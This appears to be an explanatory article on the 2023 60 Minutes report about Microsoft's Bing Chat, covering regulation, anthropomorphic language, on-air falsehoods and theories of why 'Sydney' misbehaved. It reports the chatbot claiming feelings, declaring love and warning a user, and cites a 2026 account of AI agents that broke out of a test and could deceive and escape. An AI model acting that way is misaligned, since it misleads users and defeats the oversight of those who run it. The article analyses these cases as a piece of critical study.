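In the broadcast, Timnit Gebru drew comparisons with drug companies and with food producers, whose products government agencies inspect. She told Stahl that both industries have to disclose what tests they have done and whom their products harm.

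Clinical trials are also tests on people, so the comparison is consistent with Mehdi's point that a lab is not enough, but it shows what else such a test needs. Participants know that they are in a trial and what the risks are, someone collects their reports of side effects, and an outside authority decides whether the next stage can begin. Microsoft's February preview met some of these conditions, because people had joined a waiting list for something the company called a preview. The Indian tests fell much further short of them. Users did not know that they were talking to GPT-4, according to Madhyamam, and a complaint about the chatbot's behaviour went to a representative who did not recognise the product.

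The comparison is less helpful for deciding what a regulator should measure. A drug treats a particular illness, so a trial can count how many patients recover. People use a chatbot for weddings, furniture and much else, and Microsoft was changing Bing from day to day. A regulator would have to decide which failures matter and how much a chatbot can change before it needs a new test.

Stahl asked Smith about less responsible companies, including smaller firms and the Chinese company Baidu. He replied that governments would have to make rules and laws because that was "the only way to avoid a race to the bottom". Smith had earlier given the race with China as a reason to welcome the technology, but now he gave competition as the reason companies could not be left to police themselves. The two positions are compatible if the rules bind every competitor, but an American regulator could not bind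 Baidu in China.

She then asked whether he would accept a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for technology. "I think I probably would," he said, adding that "something like a digital regulatory commission" could be what the public wanted and needed if it was designed well. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but Smith did not say whether his commission could delay a chatbot's release.

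Microsoft filled in some of the detail in May 2023 with a five-point blueprint, which Microsoft's *India’s AI Opportunity* (2023) adapted for India that August. It called for:

- government-led safety frameworks
- "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure
- a legal framework that follows the architecture of the technology
- transparency, with access to AI for academics and nonprofit organisations
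- partnerships between governments and companies on the social problems that AI brings

Speaking to CNN, Smith compared the brakes to those in lifts and school buses. He said people should be able to slow or stop an AI system that runs an electricity grid, both in the application and in the data centre behind it. He wanted industry to write technical standards and governments to make everyone follow them. He thought Congress could pass some guardrails by the end of 2023 if it chose its priorities and did not "boil the ocean", and he suggested starting with foreign influence operations in the 2024 election. He rejected a six-month pause in development and said governments should use those months to speed up their work on safety.

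Little of this would have affected the launch of Bing. The safety brakes would not have applied, because a search chatbot does not control infrastructure such as a power grid. The Indian edition of the blueprint presented the new Bing as a case study in Microsoft's responsible approach to AI.

Microsoft went further in October 2023, supporting coordinated global licensing of frontier models, the most capable ones, in the same document that described the Deployment Safety Board. This is according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A licence is much closer to what Stahl had asked about, and a global scheme would at least address the problem of Baidu. Licensing could also suit Microsoft, which can afford to comply with rules that might bankrupt a small competitor.

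Smith's call for regulation became firmer and more specific in the seven months after the broadcast, moving from "probably" to support for licences. He wanted rules for future AI, but his view of the launch did not change, and he never conceded that Microsoft should have waited for rules before releasing Bing.

The safety board is a good argument for Smith's call for regulation. Microsoft told the British government that it had created the board "well ahead of regulation", as proof that a company could hold itself to a standard that no law required. If the accounts of the Indian test are correct, Microsoft ignored the board when it was inconvenient and faced no penalty. As Semafor noted, the ethics consultant Reid Blackman had written in The New York Times in February 2023 that expecting companies to make great financial sacrifices that the law does not demand was "a hopeless strategy at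 scale".

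## How the report explained chatbot misbehaviour to a general audience

Most viewers of 60 Minutes had never used Bing Chat, which was still open only to testers. They had to learn what Sydney was from how Stahl and Smith talked about it. Both spoke of it as a living thing for part of the interview, although Smith began by denying that it was alive.

### The words Stahl and Smith used

Stahl introduced Sydney as an "alter ego" that seemed to some people to have gone rogue. According to the CBS News transcript, she called it "she", said that it had claimed to have feelings, and found it "chilling". Smith answered that people need to recognise when they are talking to a machine. Stahl then asked, "Did you kill her?" Smith said he did not think "she was ever alive" and was confident that she was no longer "wandering around the countryside". When Stahl referred to "this creature", he replied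 that the creature had jumped the guardrails. He was partly joking, and the transcript marks the laughter, but within a few exchanges he had adopted both "she" and "creature" from Stahl.

Stahl's wording conveyed what it was like to use the chatbot, which had unsettled several experienced reporters. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to non-human things, as largely instinctive. Bing Chat encouraged this habit by writing in the first person, declaring its love and, as TIME noted, ending its warning to von Hagen with a smiley face.

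The same wording made Sydney sound like a separate being inside Bing, which it was not. The same model declared its love for Roose and gave him sensible advice about rakes in one conversation. Asking whether Smith had killed "her" suggested that Microsoft had found and removed the culprit, when the company had mainly shortened conversations and blocked some topics.

Microsoft's executives also described the company's role differently depending on how well the chatbot had behaved. Mehdi, demonstrating how Bing refuses to discuss bombs, explained that "we come back and we say" sorry, presenting the reply as Microsoft's own. When Smith described the failure, he attributed it to a creature that users had prompted, rather than to Microsoft.

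*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a newsletter article about later coverage of ChatGPT, objects to this kind of storytelling. It criticises The Wall Street Journal for treating the chatbot "like a remorseful character" after it produced an apology on request, instead of concentrating on OpenAI's failure to protect a vulnerable user. The objection applies less to Stahl, because she put her questions about Bing's chatbot to the president of Microsoft, the company responsible for it.

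Smith attributed her alarm to "a lifetime of science fiction". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as human, but it also lists natural language, an emotional tone and the words people use to describe AI systems as factors. Microsoft had some control over the chatbot's tone, and Smith could choose whether to call it a creature.

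Stahl's language went well beyond what is usual in print. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) analysed 18,032 articles published by 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of the 1,631 that centred on language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent credited it with humanlike thought, and the researchers found none that gave it emotions. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied, as Smith did, that it was an agent. People speak more loosely in television interviews than journalists write, which may account for some of the difference.

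It is less certain whether such language changes what people believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read about how the models "think", for example, while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". They compared how far each group's opinions moved on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of the measures and was inconclusive on the other.

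This counts against the fear that a few humanlike phrases will lead an audience to blame the machine and excuse its maker. However, participants in the experiment read much milder language than Stahl's, and read it only once, so the experiment could not measure the effect of hearing such language for years.

In September 2026 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, repeated Smith's point in an essay that CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026) described as nearly 6,000 words long. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) called AI systems "internally hollow" and said that they do not feel, experience or suffer. He was criticising Anthropic, a competitor, which trains its model Claude on a document that treats the model's moral status as uncertain. He argued that Claude then repeats this uncertainty, and that its developers take the repetition as a sign that the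 uncertainty may be justified.

If Suleyman's argument is right, it reflects worse on Microsoft than anything Smith said in 2023. Smith attributed the impression that Sydney was a person to the films and books viewers had grown up with. Suleyman's argument implies that when a model talks about its inner life, people should look first at how its developers trained and instructed it, and Sydney's developers were OpenAI and Microsoft.

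Suleyman also used the language of agency, describing AI agents that had broken out of a test as able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". Such verbs are hard to replace because they are the shortest way to describe what a system did. They need not imply that it felt anything, though "self-sacrifice" comes close. His position is also less absolute than the essay suggests. That November, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious.

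### Three falsehoods on air

Viewers saw three examples of false text, each with a different cause. Stahl drew one general lesson, that the chatbot "gets things wrong".

The first false answer in the report came from Bing. Its safeguard worked when Mehdi asked about making a bomb, but the reply included the false "fun fact" that "3% of the ice in Antarctic glaciers is penguin urine." Mehdi said he had not known that, and Stahl asked, "Who knew that?" She did not reveal until later in the broadcast that CBS had checked the claim and found that penguins do not urinate.

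CBS was right to reject the fun fact, but its own correction was too simple. Birds turn their nitrogen waste into uric acid, which does not dissolve in water, according to OpenStax's *Nitrogenous Wastes*. Live Science's *Do birds pee?* adds that this uric acid comes out as a solid. Mammals turn their nitrogen waste into urea and dilute it. A penguin therefore does not pass a stream of liquid as a person does, but its kidneys do make urine. According to the lecture notes *Avian Reptilian Osmoregulation Notes*, birds have no bladder, and the urine runs from the kidneys into the cloaca, the chamber that also receives waste from the gut. A better reason to doubt the fun fact is that Antarctic ice forms from snow, most of which falls far inland from any penguin colony.

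A filter for dangerous content is not designed to stop a harmless falsehood about penguins, so Bing could give a reply that was safe but wrong. Nobody on air explained whether the model had made up the fun fact about penguins or picked it from a list. If it came from a list, the mistake was a person's rather than a hallucination by the model.

ChatGPT's claim that Stahl had worked for NBC for 20 years was a hallucination in the proper sense. Pavlick had asked a plain question and got a fluent, false answer. She gave the best technical explanation in the broadcast, saying that ChatGPT does not understand that it is wrong, and that NBC and CBS are "kind of the same thing as far as it's concerned". The two networks' names appear in much the same sentences, about anchors, correspondents and long careers, so a model that has learned which words go together can easily produce the wrong one.

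Stahl called this a softball question, but it was probably harder for ChatGPT than the one about the debt ceiling, which it had answered well. Thousands of writers have explained the debt ceiling in nearly the same way, but far fewer have written about Stahl's career, and a single wrong word can make a biography inaccurate.

The filibuster article differed from the other examples because Marcus had asked for a falsehood. He gave only the name "McCarthy", and ChatGPT added the title "senator". The best-known McCarthy in Congress at the time was Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, where members cannot filibuster. Marcus complained that ChatGPT had not pointed out that no such legislation existed. ChatGPT had no web access, so it could not check that week's news, and the willingness he objected to also lets a novelist use it to write an imaginary newspaper story. ChatGPT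 should still be more careful when someone asks for a news article about a real politician.

Stahl's narration did not clearly separate hallucination from propaganda. She introduced the word "hallucinating", said that hallucination raised fears of propaganda, and immediately gave the filibuster as an example. But a company can reduce hallucinations by making its model more accurate, and a more accurate model might write better propaganda. When Stahl complained about the errors, Smith also grouped different problems together, promising progress on "hateful comments or inaccurate statements".

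Marcus called such output "authoritative bulls***" and said that only a real expert could tell the true parts from the false ones. A Microsoft vice president and an experienced correspondent had already shown this by accepting the penguin fun fact when they read it. Marcus's phrase was memorable and fair, and it fits Nguyen and Wischnewski's finding that journalists sometimes use humanlike terms to attack chatbots as well as to promote them.

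### What viewers heard about the causes

Stahl offered another explanation, besides Pavlick's point about incomplete understanding and Marcus's about deliberate misuse. She said that the developers fed computers enormous amounts of text from the internet, including racist and anti-Semitic ideas, misinformation about vaccines and Russian propaganda. These points are all sound, but no one connected any of them to Sydney.

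Nobody in the broadcast said that a language model works by predicting the next words, which is the most useful fact about it. Without that fact, the training data sounds like a collection of bad statements that the chatbot occasionally repeats. A viewer who knew it could have worked out that the conversation so far shapes the next reply, and so why Microsoft's remedy was to keep conversations short.

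Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, had said in TIME in February that Sydney's behaviour was "not coded behavior", because developers do not build such systems by choosing what to put into them. Viewers may also have assumed that someone at Microsoft had written Sydney's lines.

### Sydney as a role and as a training failure

By the time of the broadcast, people who study AI were already discussing two better explanations of Sydney. One was that the model was playing a part. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that his best guess was that the chatbot's behaviour was closer to "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" than to pursuing goals of its own. He had no access to Bing Chat and was relying on tweets and articles.

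His guess fits the conversations well. A model trained on internet text has learned from a great deal of fiction about machines that have secrets and long for freedom. Microsoft's hidden instructions gave the chatbot a confidential name, and Roose asked it about its dark side. A confession is the most likely next line in such a scene. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed the idea later in 2023, in *Role play with large language models*. They proposed that people can talk about what a chatbot wants as they would talk about a character in a play, without attributing wants to the system itself. On this view, Stahl could keep saying "she" as long as she was referring to the character.

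The other explanation, misalignment, explains better than role play why Bing Chat took up this part so readily, even after von Hagen's fairly neutral question, when ChatGPT usually dodged such invitations. A system is misaligned when it behaves in ways its makers did not want. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected examples in a February 2023 post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and he was surprised at how bad Bing Chat's seemed to be. He also raised a "scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat ran on a larger model and that failures like these are harder to remove from larger models.

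A long comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* offered a less frightening explanation. The commenter guessed that the model was a hastily developed GPT-4 that had learned from sample dialogues but had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to reward a model for replies that people judge helpful or polite and penalise it for bad ones. The commenter was right about GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training, and the commenter later took this as proof of the rest of the guess, but the warning did not establish which kind of training the model lacked.

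If the commenter was right that Microsoft had left out a known step, Sydney was the result of carelessness, and other companies could avoid the problem by including the step. Another commenter called this good news for the method. The first commenter disagreed, because users had already found ways around ChatGPT's safety training. Leahy went further and compared such training to a mask with a smiley face, which stays on "if you don't push it too far". Copilot's disturbing replies to users in 2024 suggest that the problem was not confined to one hurried release, but they do not show who was right about the cause.

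Leahy also called Sydney "a warning shot". The same commenter later objected to that phrase, arguing that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same behaviour can alarm one person and look to another like a small bug that engineers have already patched. Stahl and Smith disagreed in this way, and viewers could not judge between them without an account of what had gone wrong.

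The two explanations are compatible. A model can play a part without feeling anything, and that part can be one its developers never wanted. Smith was therefore probably right that there was no one there to kill. But this is less comforting than he made it sound, because text can frighten or persuade a user whether or not a person wrote it, and Karnofsky added that acting out a story "could be dangerous too". Karnofsky was more disturbed that nobody could say clearly why Bing Chat behaved as it did. Pavlick's remark about researchers' limited understanding was the closest viewers came to hearing this.

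### Whether the report was fearmongering

Smith gave the first and last answers in the report and speaks 15 times in the transcript, while Marcus speaks three times and Gebru once. Viewers also watched chatbots help with a wedding, a loveseat and the debt ceiling before they heard from either critic. The report was therefore not one-sided fearmongering, as the technology commentator Shelly Palmer claimed. If anything, it was gentle with Microsoft, since it left out the complaints from India.

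The charge of fearmongering is slightly stronger. Stahl said that Sydney had scared her and that she did not scare easily. Alarming material can also change people's views, as Hou and colleagues found when they gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After a single reading, the participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. But one of those articles compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, while Stahl's report dealt mostly with wrong facts, propaganda and the lack of oversight. Leahy had told TIME that he expected systems like Bing to become "existentially dangerous", but nobody on the programme suggested this.

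The broadcast gave Gebru less time for a more immediate concern, bias in language models. It used only her call for oversight, and CBS published her explanation of why the models are biased as a separate online video, *ChatGPT and large language model bias*.

The programme made a worse technical mistake six weeks later, when Scott Pelley said that a Google system had adapted on its own to Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". The Daily Beast reported that the paper on the model, PaLM, listed about 194 million Bengali tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. The linguist Emily Bender's accusation that CBS and Google were "peddling AI hype", reported in AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, fits Pelley's report much better than Stahl's.
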